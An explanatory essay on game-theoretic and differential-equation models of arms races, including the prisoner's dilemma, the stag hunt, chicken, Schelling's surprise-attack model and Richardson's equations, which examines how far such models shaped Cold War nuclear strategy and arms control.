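# Game-theoretic models of arms races and AI races, and their influence on policy

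## What is a race model, and what would count as influence on policy?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. It drew wide attention after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. Since the 1950s, scholars have used it to explain why states arm against each other at great cost, often without becoming safer. Since 2013, a smaller literature has applied it to the companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI), particularly to the worry that developers will cut safety work to finish first.

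A race model is a formal model in which rivals gain by being first or strongest and each one's best choice depends on the others' choices. In a formal model, the modeller writes down who the rivals are, what each can do and how each values every possible outcome, and then derives how they will behave. Finding out whether anyone in a ministry or a company ever acted on such a derivation requires a different kind of evidence from checking whether it is correct.

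### Two rivals, two choices

Two rival states or companies, A and B, are developing the same powerful technology. Each must decide, without knowing what the other has decided, whether to hold back (test more, build less, keep to an agreement) or go as fast as it can. A and B are the players, restraint and speed are their strategies, and the value a player places on an outcome is its payoff. Their choices can produce four outcomes, and a payoff matrix is a table that gives both players' payoffs for each one.

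Suppose that each rival would most like to speed ahead while the other holds back. Its second choice is that both hold back, which spares it the cost of a race. A race between the two comes third, and worst of all is to hold back while the other speeds ahead. With 4 for the best outcome, 1 for the worst, and A's rank written first, the matrix looks like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B speeds |
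|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A speeds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B chooses restraint, A gets 4 from speed and 3 from restraint. If B chooses speed, A gets 2 from speed and 1 from restraint. Speed is therefore A's dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. B ranks the outcomes the same way, so speed is B's dominant strategy too. Both choose speed and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had chosen restraint.

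Mutual speed is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. If A alone switched to restraint, it would fall from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either player could rise from 3 to 4 by switching to speed.

Any game with this ranking is a prisoner's dilemma. The literature calls restraint "cooperation" and speed "defection", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S. T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker" payoff of the lone cooperator. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so speed is dominant whether a government regards the step from 2 down to 1 as a nuisance or as the end of the nation. A player doesn't need to know what its rival wants, because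 its own payoffs make speed the better choice whatever the rival does. Goodwill and better information alone therefore don't help two players in this position.

### Swapping two ranks

Each of the next three games swaps two adjacent outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma ranking. The first swaps the top two, so each rival prefers mutual restraint to a solitary lead, perhaps because it thinks a rushed version of the technology would be dangerous no matter who had it.

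| Coordination game | B restrains | B speeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A speeds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Speed is no longer the dominant strategy. Mutual restraint and mutual speed are both equilibria, and both players prefer the first. This game is also called the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau that the political scientist Robert Jervis retold in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but any one of them can desert to catch a rabbit and leave the rest with nothing. Every hunter wants the stag most, but he may still desert because he fears that another hunter has misunderstood the plan, lacks self-control or doubts a third member of the party. If the ranks in the table were actual payoffs, A would do better to choose restraint whenever it thought B was more than 50% likely to do the same. A government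 in this position can try to raise that probability through inspections, talks and visible first steps. It doesn't need penalties to make restraint attractive, because both sides already prefer mutual restraint.

Swapping each side's two lowest-ranked outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma makes a race between them the worst outcome for both.

| Chicken | B restrains | B speeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
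| **A speeds** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The game of Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face. It has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each of them one player speeds and the other yields. A player that could convince its rival that it will never yield would win, so a public and irrevocable commitment is tempting, but if both players commit, they crash. An adviser who cares only about one player's advantage would therefore give the opposite advice to one who wants to avoid the crash.

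The last exchange concerns the two middle ranks. Here each rival would rather race than have both hold back.

| Deadlock | B restrains | B speeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A speeds** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Speed is the dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so an observer would see the same behaviour. But here both players prefer racing to mutual restraint. A treaty requiring restraint would leave both worse off by their own standards, and proposing one would be pointless unless their preferences changed first. The race may still harm people outside the game.

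In three of these four games, it is an equilibrium for both rivals to race, so we cannot tell which game they are in just from seeing them race. We need another source for how each rival ranks the possible outcomes, and the policy advice depends almost entirely on those rankings.

Officials ranked outcomes this way long before they learned game theory. Jervis reproduced a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson favoured building. He did not mention the fourth outcome, in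 which neither side builds, and Jervis remarked that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

We can partly work out the missing rank from what Nicholson did write. He thought two railways would leave Britain poorer and no safer, so he must have ranked no railways above two. That rules out deadlock, at least on the British side. It also rules out chicken, because he thought a lone Russian line was worse than a pair. He did not say whether a lone British line was worth more to Britain than no lines. If it was, Britain had the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. If not, it had those of a coordination game, and a message to St Petersburg might have served it better than a railway.

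### The experiment of 1950

The prisoner's dilemma comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. Historians still dispute how much practical influence game theory had there. Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game to test whether real people choose the Nash equilibrium, not to model an arms race. As Roth (1993) explained in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, they expected a game in which players earn much less at the equilibrium than by cooperating to be a demanding test.

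In January 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play such a game one hundred times in a row. The players could communicate only through their choices. The payoffs were in pennies and slightly favored the second player. When both cooperated, the first player earned half a cent and the second earned one cent. When both defected, the first got nothing and the second got half a cent. When only one defected, he earned one cent if he was the first player and two if he was the second, and the other player lost a cent.

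If both players had defected in all 100 rounds, which was the equilibrium, the first would have earned nothing and the second 50 cents. Cooperating in every round would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, the first player cooperated 68 times and the second 78 times. Given these counts and the earnings, both must have cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. According to the players' logs, the first player resented his smaller share and regularly defected to make the earnings more equal. The second punished him on the next move and wrote "The stinker" in his notes. Both cooperated from round 83 to round 98, then the first player defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100.

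Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium as a description of how people behave. In his published report, *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the usual theory. Nash, who saw a draft, objected that the two players had played one long game, so its hundred rounds should not be treated as separate tests. Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their interpretation. Nash had the stronger theoretical argument, though he too expected something like cooperation over so many rounds, and he was struck by how inefficiently the players had pursued it.

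One pair of colleagues playing for pennies cannot show how people in general behave. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, reported that other early experiments found much less cooperation, and attributed the disagreement largely to differences between economists' and psychologists' techniques.

A few months later, in May 1950, the mathematician Albert Tucker needed a way to present the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford, so he made up the story of two suspects in separate cells, each with an incentive to confess. His handout was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "prisoner's dilemma" seems to have first appeared in print in a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

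### Repetition and the security dilemma

Nash's comments contain the main reason why cooperation can survive in a repeated game, one that the same players play over many rounds, so that each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. Let a player cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever, a strategy now called grim trigger. Let δ be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defection brings T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

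δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Treating the ranks 4, 3 and 2 as amounts gives a threshold of one half. For the unequal payoffs at RAND, the threshold is one half for the first player and two thirds for the second, who had more to gain from cheating. The result fails if both players know which round is the last, because they then have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Each player must also be able to tell whether the other has cooperated. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) counts this ability among the things on which cooperation between states depends. Even then, permanent defection by both sides remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts. In a race, if the winner gains a lasting lead, the loser may have no later round in which to retaliate.

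The security dilemma, despite the similar name, describes a situation and has no payoff matrix of its own. Jervis used the term to mean that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a navy strong enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid any other country's coast and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended. Two states that want only to be safe can therefore frighten each other into arming. Jervis thought this process is driven mainly by the fear of exploitation, the outcome in which one side holds back and the other does not. If a state could survive that outcome, it can wait and see. In his example, the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could tolerate the Soviet Union getting ahead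 for a time, while advocates foresaw near-certain catastrophe. He also thought the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones.

Jervis added that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. The two camps in the hydrogen bomb debate assigned different values to the same outcome in the matrix. Anyone who changed the value a leader assigned to that outcome, with a model or by other means, could change the policy.

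### What counts as influence

Scholars of government commonly distinguish three ways officials use research. Instrumental use means relying on a finding to reach a decision. Conceptual use means drawing on research for the terms in which they think about a problem. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a decision they have already made. The distinction owes most to Carol Weiss, although *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguished seven meanings, which the list of three condenses.

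Instrumental use of a race model would leave the clearest evidence. Ideally, there would be a memorandum, dated before the decision, that cites a derivation and relies on it. For example, it might recommend a treaty with frequent inspections because detecting cheating early keeps the value of future cooperation above the threshold for restraint. The test is whether a different result from the derivation would have changed the recommendation. A memorandum that mentions a model in passing but bases its recommendation on intelligence reports and budgets would fail this test.

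Such documents may be rare even where research matters a good deal. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticised the idea of a lone decision-maker who starts with a question, searches for studies, weighs them and applies the result. Weiss argued in 1977 that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to a problem. Carrie Conaway, who has worked in both research and education policy, thinks this conceptual use is likely to be far more common than instrumental use. Finding no cited theorems in an archive is therefore weak evidence that game theory had no effect.

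A change of vocabulary is one sign of conceptual use. Officials who used to write about a threat or a rivalry begin to write about a prisoner's dilemma or a first-mover advantage, meaning what the winner of a race gains over the runner-up. But people often call any regrettable competition a "prisoner's dilemma", so a change in the options under discussion is better evidence. If someone had shown Nicholson a payoff matrix in 1903, he would have found it hard to overlook the empty fourth cell, mutual restraint. A second draft that discussed it would have been evidence of influence.

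His memorandum has most of the structure of a game but owes nothing to game theory, which shows that an official's reasoning can resemble a model without being influenced by it. Resemblance is weak evidence of influence unless there is also a route from the model to the official, such as a briefing, a course or an adviser who moved from a research institute into government, and the dates are in the right order. Landry and colleagues, in *The Ladder of Research Utilization*, report the criticism that conceptual and symbolic use are catch-all categories, and a historian determined to find influence can count almost anything as conceptual use. A claim of conceptual use is stronger when it names something officials would otherwise have failed to consider, or would have considered and rejected.

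One sign of symbolic use is that officials cite a model only after making the decision. Minutes or early drafts record the decision without the citation, which first appears in a later version, a press release or testimony to a legislature. Another sign is that officials cite a model whose assumptions don't fit their case, or omit an equally prominent model that supports the opposite conclusion. Such a citation is not evidence that the model produced the original decision, but it can still help the policy survive criticism or lead later officials to take the model seriously.

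## Did game theory shape nuclear strategy?

Many histories of the Cold War credit game theory with guiding American nuclear strategy in the 1950s and early 1960s. Lawrence Freedman, author of a standard history of the subject, wrote in the early 1980s that payoff matrices had been the "sine qua non of a serious strategist" until the mid-1960s. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz suggested in 1970 that game theory had become the "operational codebook" of the Kennedy administration. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan described how RAND's analysts taught a generation of political and military leaders to think about the bomb, and he tried at length to connect their strategy to game theory.

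After looking for the models themselves, the game theorist Barry O'Neill concluded in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) that the belief that game theory shaped nuclear strategy is a myth. The belief is understandable, because RAND employed game theorists and nuclear strategists in the same years, and John von Neumann advised the government on nuclear weapons and missiles. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote some of the best-known work on deterrence, also shared a Nobel prize in 2005 for game-theoretic analysis of conflict and cooperation.

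### The missing models

O'Neill counted a work as a game model only if it stated its assumptions precisely and derived each party's best strategy. He found almost no such models in the writings that founded nuclear strategy. Apart from one or two early cases, the serious attempts to model international strategy as a game date from the later 1960s, and some were done under arms-control research contracts. By then the strategists had settled their main doctrines.

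When O'Neill checked the citations that other writers had offered as proof of game theory's influence, most were about something else. Some concerned war games, in which people act out the parts of governments, or systems analysis, which compares the costs and effects of weapons. Others used poker or chess as a metaphor. RAND did apply game theory, but mostly to military tactics. Kaplan cited the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who judged that American bomber bases near the Soviet Union were open to surprise attack. O'Neill replied that looking at a war from the enemy's side must be as old as warfare.

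A few strategists did print payoff matrices. Daniel Ellsberg and Glenn Snyder used them to study deterrence, and Schelling used them to study whether a threat is credible. But they assigned a probability to each of the adversary's moves and chose the action with the best average result, a method mathematicians had known for centuries. The 50% threshold given earlier for the coordination game comes from the same method. In game theory proper, the analyst works out what the adversary will do from the adversary's own payoffs. None of the three calculated an equilibrium in this work.

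Freedman illustrated the early strategists' thinking with the matrix for chicken. According to O'Neill, that matrix did not exist until 1965, when Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and peace activist, defined it. Bertrand Russell, another peace activist, had compared the arms race to the teenage dare called chicken in 1957, and the strategists discussed his comparison without turning it into a formal game.

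O'Neill also cited people with direct knowledge of the field. Roy Licklider surveyed 177 nuclear strategists outside government and found two mathematicians among them. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a strategic research centre, estimated in 1965 that its reports would fill twenty feet of shelving, and that he could count on one hand the pages that discussed any game-theory concept. Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations who knew the leading strategists, wrote in 1967 that most of them did not use the theory and "would be at a loss to give any account of it".

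Licklider's figure is weak evidence, since an economist such as Schelling could use game theory without being a mathematician. Brennan's is better because he counted pages and included classified reports, though he covered only one institute. RAND's record is harder to reconcile with the claim that game theory shaped strategy. John Williams, one of the two players in the 1950 experiment, had hoped to build a team there around game theory. If the team had modeled grand strategy, it should have left reports, but O'Neill knew of only two arguable examples. These were a 1959 study by Herbert Goldhamer and colleagues, which left out information needed to define the game, and work by Schelling.

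The belief has persisted despite all this. The political scientist Frank Zagare wrote in *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare, 2018) that game models came into wide use among strategic analysts soon after 1944, though the early applications he listed were tactical.

### Von Neumann and preventive war

Von Neumann may have turned game theory directly into policy advice. He thought that an all-out nuclear war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and that the United States should attack first. The economist Alexander Field argued in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) that von Neumann reached this view by treating the confrontation as a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides. Since no nuclear war followed, Field concluded that game theory offers little guidance about such conflicts.

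Zagare disputed both the history and the logic. Field's main source was a book by William Poundstone, but Poundstone thought it unlikely that von Neumann or anyone else around 1950 saw the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. He found it more plausible that von Neumann, if he pictured a game at all, pictured a zero-sum one, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. O'Neill also reported that von Neumann avoided game concepts when he thought about international affairs.

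On the logic, Zagare pointed out that nobody gains by moving first in a prisoner's dilemma, because the result is mutual defection even if one side sees the other's choice before responding. This objection only partly succeeds. A government that believed it was in such a game would still have a reason to attack, because attacking would be its dominant strategy. But it would have no reason to attack before the other side did, which was the whole point of preventive war.

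Field's history contains better evidence against the influence of game theory here. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make nuclear weapons before it became a threat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in 1947 that offence would be the only general means of defence in atomic warfare. Both statements predate the prisoner's dilemma, which Flood and Dresher devised in 1950. Preventive war had powerful advocates who did not need game theory to make their case, but President Eisenhower still approved a policy paper rejecting it in the fall of 1954.

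### Schelling's model of surprise attack

The most widely cited early game model grew out of a worry that a false alarm could start a nuclear war. By November 1957 the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, was placing up to a third of them on fifteen-minute alert so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. But a false warning could also send them into the air. When the command's chief briefed the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own weapons.

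That same month Schelling, on sabbatical in London, finished the first version of a paper on this problem, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958). He asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks *he* is about to, and so on.

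The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960). Schelling first tried to model the burglar story as a game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5.

| Schelling's opening game | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs make a coordination game, although Jervis and others have described the paper as a study of the prisoner's dilemma. Schelling assumed that two players who both prefer peace to every other outcome will choose to wait. He then added a source of fear by giving each side a known probability, p, of attacking even when it has decided to wait, because of a mistake, irrationality or a hidden preference for war.

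Write h for the value of a successful surprise attack. If B has decided to wait, A can expect (1 − p) − ph from waiting and (1 − p)h from attacking. Waiting is better as long as

p < 1 − h.

With h at 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Schelling worked out what happens on either side of it by recalculating the payoffs to include the unwanted attacks:

| Each side's p | Both decide to wait | Attack a side that decided to wait | Decide to wait and face an attack | Both decide to attack |
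|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

At 0.2 the players are worse off than before but still do best by waiting. At 0.8 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both attack. If only one side is above the threshold, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side attacks too because it expects this.

Schelling had been looking for a game that behaved like the burglar story, in which a small fear grows by stages into a large one. In this game, however, fears below the threshold had no effect on anyone's decision, and fears above it led straight to war. Letting the players move in turn, with several chances to attack, made no difference. He concluded that a game about decisions could not produce a gradual rise in probabilities, so he built a different model.

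In the new model, each side chooses how sensitive to make its warning system, rather than whether to attack. A more sensitive system is more likely to detect a real attack, but also more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and trigger retaliation against an enemy that has done nothing. A side that grows more afraid of attack will usually accept more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its opponent, which responds in the same way.

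Suppose that each side raises its chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point whenever the other's chance rises by one point. If something pushes A's chance up by one point, B's rises by half a point, A's by a further quarter, B's by an eighth, and so on. A's increases add up to one and a third points, and there they stop. In general, if a and b are the two sides' responses to a one-point rise, the original disturbance grows by a factor of

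1/(1 − ab),

provided that ab is less than 1. Schelling called an equilibrium that meets this condition stable. If ab is 1 or more, each round of fear is at least as large as the last, and the process runs away.

### Where "stability" came from, and what it was used for

Stability became one of the central ideas of nuclear strategy and arms control, and historians usually treat it as a product of game theory. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traced it instead to the Keynesian economics Schelling learned in the 1940s. Keynesian economists modeled the economy as a system in which national income and total spending keep adjusting to each other. To test whether it would settle after a shock, they drew two curves and checked which one crossed the other from below. Schelling had published such graphs since 1947, and his 1958 paper contains the same test in words. His vocabulary also carried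 over. In 1946 he called an economic model without a finite multiplier "explosive", and in 1958 he wrote that the contest of warning systems could be "stable or explosive".

The parallels are close enough to be convincing, though Schelling never acknowledged the connection. He also repeatedly denied, over forty years, that game theory had mattered to nuclear strategy. His testimony can't settle either question. If Wilson is right, Schelling forgot or never noticed where one of his best ideas came from, and he may also have misjudged how much he owed to game theory. He estimated that he had spent about a hundred hours on Luce and Raiffa's textbook before writing the paper.

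The two traditions also overlap more than Wilson's contrast suggests. Schelling noted in the same chapter that if each side sets its warning system in secret, the stable point is also an equilibrium of that game. He borrowed from Keynesian economics the test of whether fear dies down after a shock, but each side was still choosing its best setting given the other's choice. His second model therefore counts as a race model even if its mathematics came from elsewhere.

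How the concept of stability entered policy is unusually well documented, because Wilson found Wohlstetter's drafts. Wohlstetter's group at RAND had been urging the Air Force to protect its bombers for years, and had set out the case in a major report in September 1956. Their argument didn't depend on the concept of stability. Schelling's paper circulated at RAND in the spring of 1958. In May the word "stability" appeared in Wohlstetter's speaking notes, and in September he pencilled a sentence about devising "a stable equilibrium" into the draft of "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which became perhaps the most famous essay in nuclear strategy. The recommendation came before the concept, which is the pattern of symbolic use.

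Wohlstetter used the word but did not adopt Schelling's result. Schelling had calculated that if two sides were equally likely to launch a deliberate sneak attack and had to have identical warning systems, their best bargain was to have none. Wohlstetter's 1956 report had recommended getting bombers into the air within minutes of an alarm. If he had relied on Schelling's model, he would have had to explain why he rejected its most striking conclusion.

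Wohlstetter had used the concept of stability to support a decision already taken, but officials later used it to help judge new ones. By December 1958 Schelling had learned RAND's way of thinking and redefined stability as a situation in which neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. The strategists William Kaufmann, Bernard Brodie and Henry Kissinger took up the term within about two years. Later debates over arms control were largely about whether a given weapon was "stabilizing" or "destabilizing", and the US Defense Department was still using strategic stability as a criterion for treaties in 2010.

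### RAND's analysts in the Pentagon

The strategists gained their most direct route to power in 1961, when Robert McNamara became secretary of defense. Kaufmann came from RAND as a consultant that year, and Li (2016), in a thesis on the period, placed him among the first civilian strategists to gain significant influence over Pentagon decisions. According to an Independent Institute review of Bruce Kuklick's book *Blind Oracles*, McNamara largely embraced the approaches of RAND's scholars.

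Kaufmann brought a doctrine called counterforce. Its advocates wanted the United States to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by striking air bases and missile sites while sparing cities, to give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities. The war plan that Kennedy inherited made little provision for such a strike. Field recounted that its largest option would have launched 3,423 nuclear weapons and killed an estimated 285 million Russians and Chinese. The next plan divided Soviet targets into five categories and began with military ones. This change in the options themselves is real evidence of influence.

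However, this influence came from strategists, and there is little sign of game theory in it. Kaufmann's argument resembles a repeated game, since each side spares the other's cities now to save its own later, but Bull and O'Neill both describe the strategists around him as working without game theory. RAND also did not persuade the Air Force to support counterforce. The Air Force chief of staff dismissed restraint in nuclear war in 1958 and supported counterforce two years later, a change Field attributes to the Navy's new Polaris submarines. Their missiles could hit cities but were too inaccurate for military targets, so counterforce preserved a task that only the Air Force could perform.

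McNamara soon lost enthusiasm for the doctrine because the Air Force used it to justify asking for ever more weapons. By 1965 he had returned to something close to the 1950s policy of threatening massive retaliation. Some critics also argued that making Soviet forces more vulnerable could tempt Moscow to strike first. Schelling, who was one of them, had modelled this fear in 1958. This argument may have reinforced McNamara's change of mind, but Field gives more weight to the budget.

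Schelling came closest to influencing a particular decision during the Berlin crisis of 1961. In July he submitted a classified paper arguing that if Kennedy used nuclear weapons, he should use only a few, selectively, to convince Soviet leaders that the war might get out of control. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put it in the president's weekend reading. A paper like this could be evidence that game theory was used to make a decision, but Kennedy never ordered the strikes, and the argument did not rest on a solved game. Commentators often derive it from the game of chicken, but the matrix for that game did not appear until four years later.

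That September Schelling ran war games at Camp David for Bundy, Kissinger and other advisers and officials. The players were strikingly reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even on a small scale. They may have learned something from such exercises that they could not have learned from a payoff matrix, but Brennan's remark that strategists made much use of "gaming" and none of game theory applies here too.

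### Rapoport's charge

Rapoport, who knew the mathematics better than most of the strategists did, made a different complaint in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). According to O'Neill's summary, he thought that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that reasoning from first principles, without evidence, could solve the dilemmas of nuclear weapons. He did not claim that the strategists had derived their policies from game theory.

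This kind of influence would leave no equations in the archives, so O'Neill's search can't refute it. There are signs that the expectation existed. In 1949 a Pentagon analyst told the journalist John McDonald that he and his colleagues hoped game theory would work "just as we hoped in 1942 that the atomic bomb would work". A review of Rapoport's books in The New York Review of Books described game theory as a way of thinking that promised to bring international conflict close to the infallibility of equations. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in *Dissent* magazine, complained that Schelling, Wohlstetter, Herman Kahn and others relied on a supposed connection with the expert findings of an academic discipline. It argued that a casual reader would conclude that anyone who opposed nuclear deterrence must be biased or ignorant. If so, game theory was used symbolically, in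 a diffuse way, to lend authority to conclusions reached by other means.

Schelling reviewed *Strategy and Conscience* and took Rapoport to be saying that strategic thinking is bad and that game theory is to blame. He called the second claim "not a bad guess" but wrong. That is a fair answer to Horowitz but a poor one to Rapoport, whose claim was about expectations. Schelling had a better answer in his own 1960 book. Although critics accused him more often than any other strategist of trusting deduction, he had warned against it there. He wrote that purely analytical reasoning from a priori considerations cannot yield the principles of successful play in games that mix conflict with common interest, and he called for experiments.

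It is also hard to blame game theory in particular, because systems analysis, wartime operations research and Keynesian economics all encouraged the belief that experts could use equations to manage large and dangerous systems. Rapoport was probably right that the belief was widespread, but the evidence doesn't show that officials would have held it less firmly without von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

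### Mental maps

The political scientist Michael Desch gave a broader account in *Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019), a history of social science and American national security. In the chapter *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, he found that academics had some direct effect on nuclear strategy but more often influenced it indirectly, through what amounts to conceptual use. They supplied the "mental road maps" that shaped how presidents and senior officials thought about the usefulness of nuclear weapons in a confrontation with another nuclear power, but they did not write the doctrine or the war plans.

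Desch also criticised the strategists for coming to value rigour and technique over practical problems. He thought that Schelling's recommendations either persuaded nobody or, in Vietnam, had "catastrophic consequences". In *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Coggins and colleagues, 2019), Peter Dombrowski noted that Schelling, one of Desch's main examples of irrelevance, had enormous influence on policy. He also suspected that decision-makers mostly look for research that supports what they already believe. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019) criticised Desch for moving between asking whether scholars were relevant, whether they had influence and whether the results were good. Leaders can follow scholars' advice and still make bad decisions, so the failure in Vietnam is no evidence that officials ignored the scholars.

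The term "mental maps" is also vague enough to cover almost anything. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* concedes that Schelling denied any direct influence on Cold War policy, but credits him with subtly affecting it through the concepts of bargaining and coercion. Testing such a claim would require naming an idea that someone in government had after encountering Schelling's work but not before.

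Schelling described one such case in the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*. John Strachey, who had been a defence minister in Britain's postwar Labour government, visited him at Harvard while writing a book on disarmament and told him how much *The Strategy of Conflict* had helped his thinking. The most elementary idea in the book had made the difference, though Schelling had guessed at more sophisticated ones. Strachey already knew that enemies can have some common interests, but he had assumed that these could be separated from the conflict. He learned from the book that common and opposing interests could be part of the same conflict, so each side might gain by restraint while remaining an opponent.

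This is conceptual use of game theory, the kind best supported by the record. It relied only on the distinction between games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and games in which both can lose, and did not require finding an equilibrium. Strachey was out of office when he learned this lesson, and it is unknown how many serving officials learned it too. Those who did were unlikely to have learned it from a matrix. In the same preface, Schelling recalled using a few two-by-two matrices in a 1970s article on arms control to show how American and Soviet attitudes to a weapon might differ. The editor of the journal, which was meant for policy makers, insisted that he remove them so they wouldn't intimidate readers.

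## Did models of arms races shape arms control?

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race is older than game theory and has no payoff matrix. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He published a first version in 1919 (Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*), but the work became widely known only in 1960, seven years after his death, when *Arms and Insecurity* appeared as a book. Later that decade, American officials spoke about arms races in similar terms, and the US government paid game theorists to study disarmament.

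### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the arms of two countries, measured for example by annual military spending. Richardson assumed that they change over time t according to

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The term ky means that the first country adds arms in proportion to what the second already has, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax represents the fatigue and expense of a large arsenal, which slow further growth. The constant g represents grievance, and is positive if the country is dissatisfied with its rival and negative if it is content. The second equation describes the other country in the same way.

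Arms stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, which happens at

x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y₀ = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

To see whether arms return to this point after a disturbance, let X and Y be the distances from it. Then dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Eliminating Y gives

d²X/dt² + (a + b)dX/dt + (ab − kl)X = 0.

The solutions are sums of two exponentials whose growth rates add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. The balance is stable when the product of the fatigue terms, ab, exceeds the product of the reaction terms, kl, because both rates are then negative and the disturbance dies away. If ab < kl, one rate is positive and the disturbance grows. Schelling's test for warning systems has the same form, with k/a and l/b as the two sides' responses.

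The two countries in the next table are identical, so one column of numbers describes both. In the stable case, k = l = 1 and a = b = 2. In the two runaway cases, k = l = 2 and a = b = 1. Grievance is 10 for each country in the first two cases and −10 in the last.

| Year | Stable, with grievance | Runaway, with grievance | Runaway, with goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 17.2 | 12.7 |
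| 2 | 8.6 | 63.9 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 190.9 | 30.1 |

The stable pair levels off at 10, while the pair with strong reactions and a grievance keeps arming without limit. In the last column, both countries are content with each other, but they start just above their balance point of 10, and mutual fear is enough to make them keep arming. If they had started at 9, their arms would have fallen to zero. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quotes Richardson's conclusion from this case, that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness. The equations also imply that disarmament doesn't last while grievances remain. If both arsenals vanished, they would start growing again at the rates g and h.

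Smith placed Richardson in a tradition of modelling meant to stop wars rather than win them. Richardson published a version of the model in a psychology monograph in 1939, as another war approached. He said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so governments that did stop to think might act differently. They could react less strongly to each other's arms, or build goodwill, which he measured by trade.

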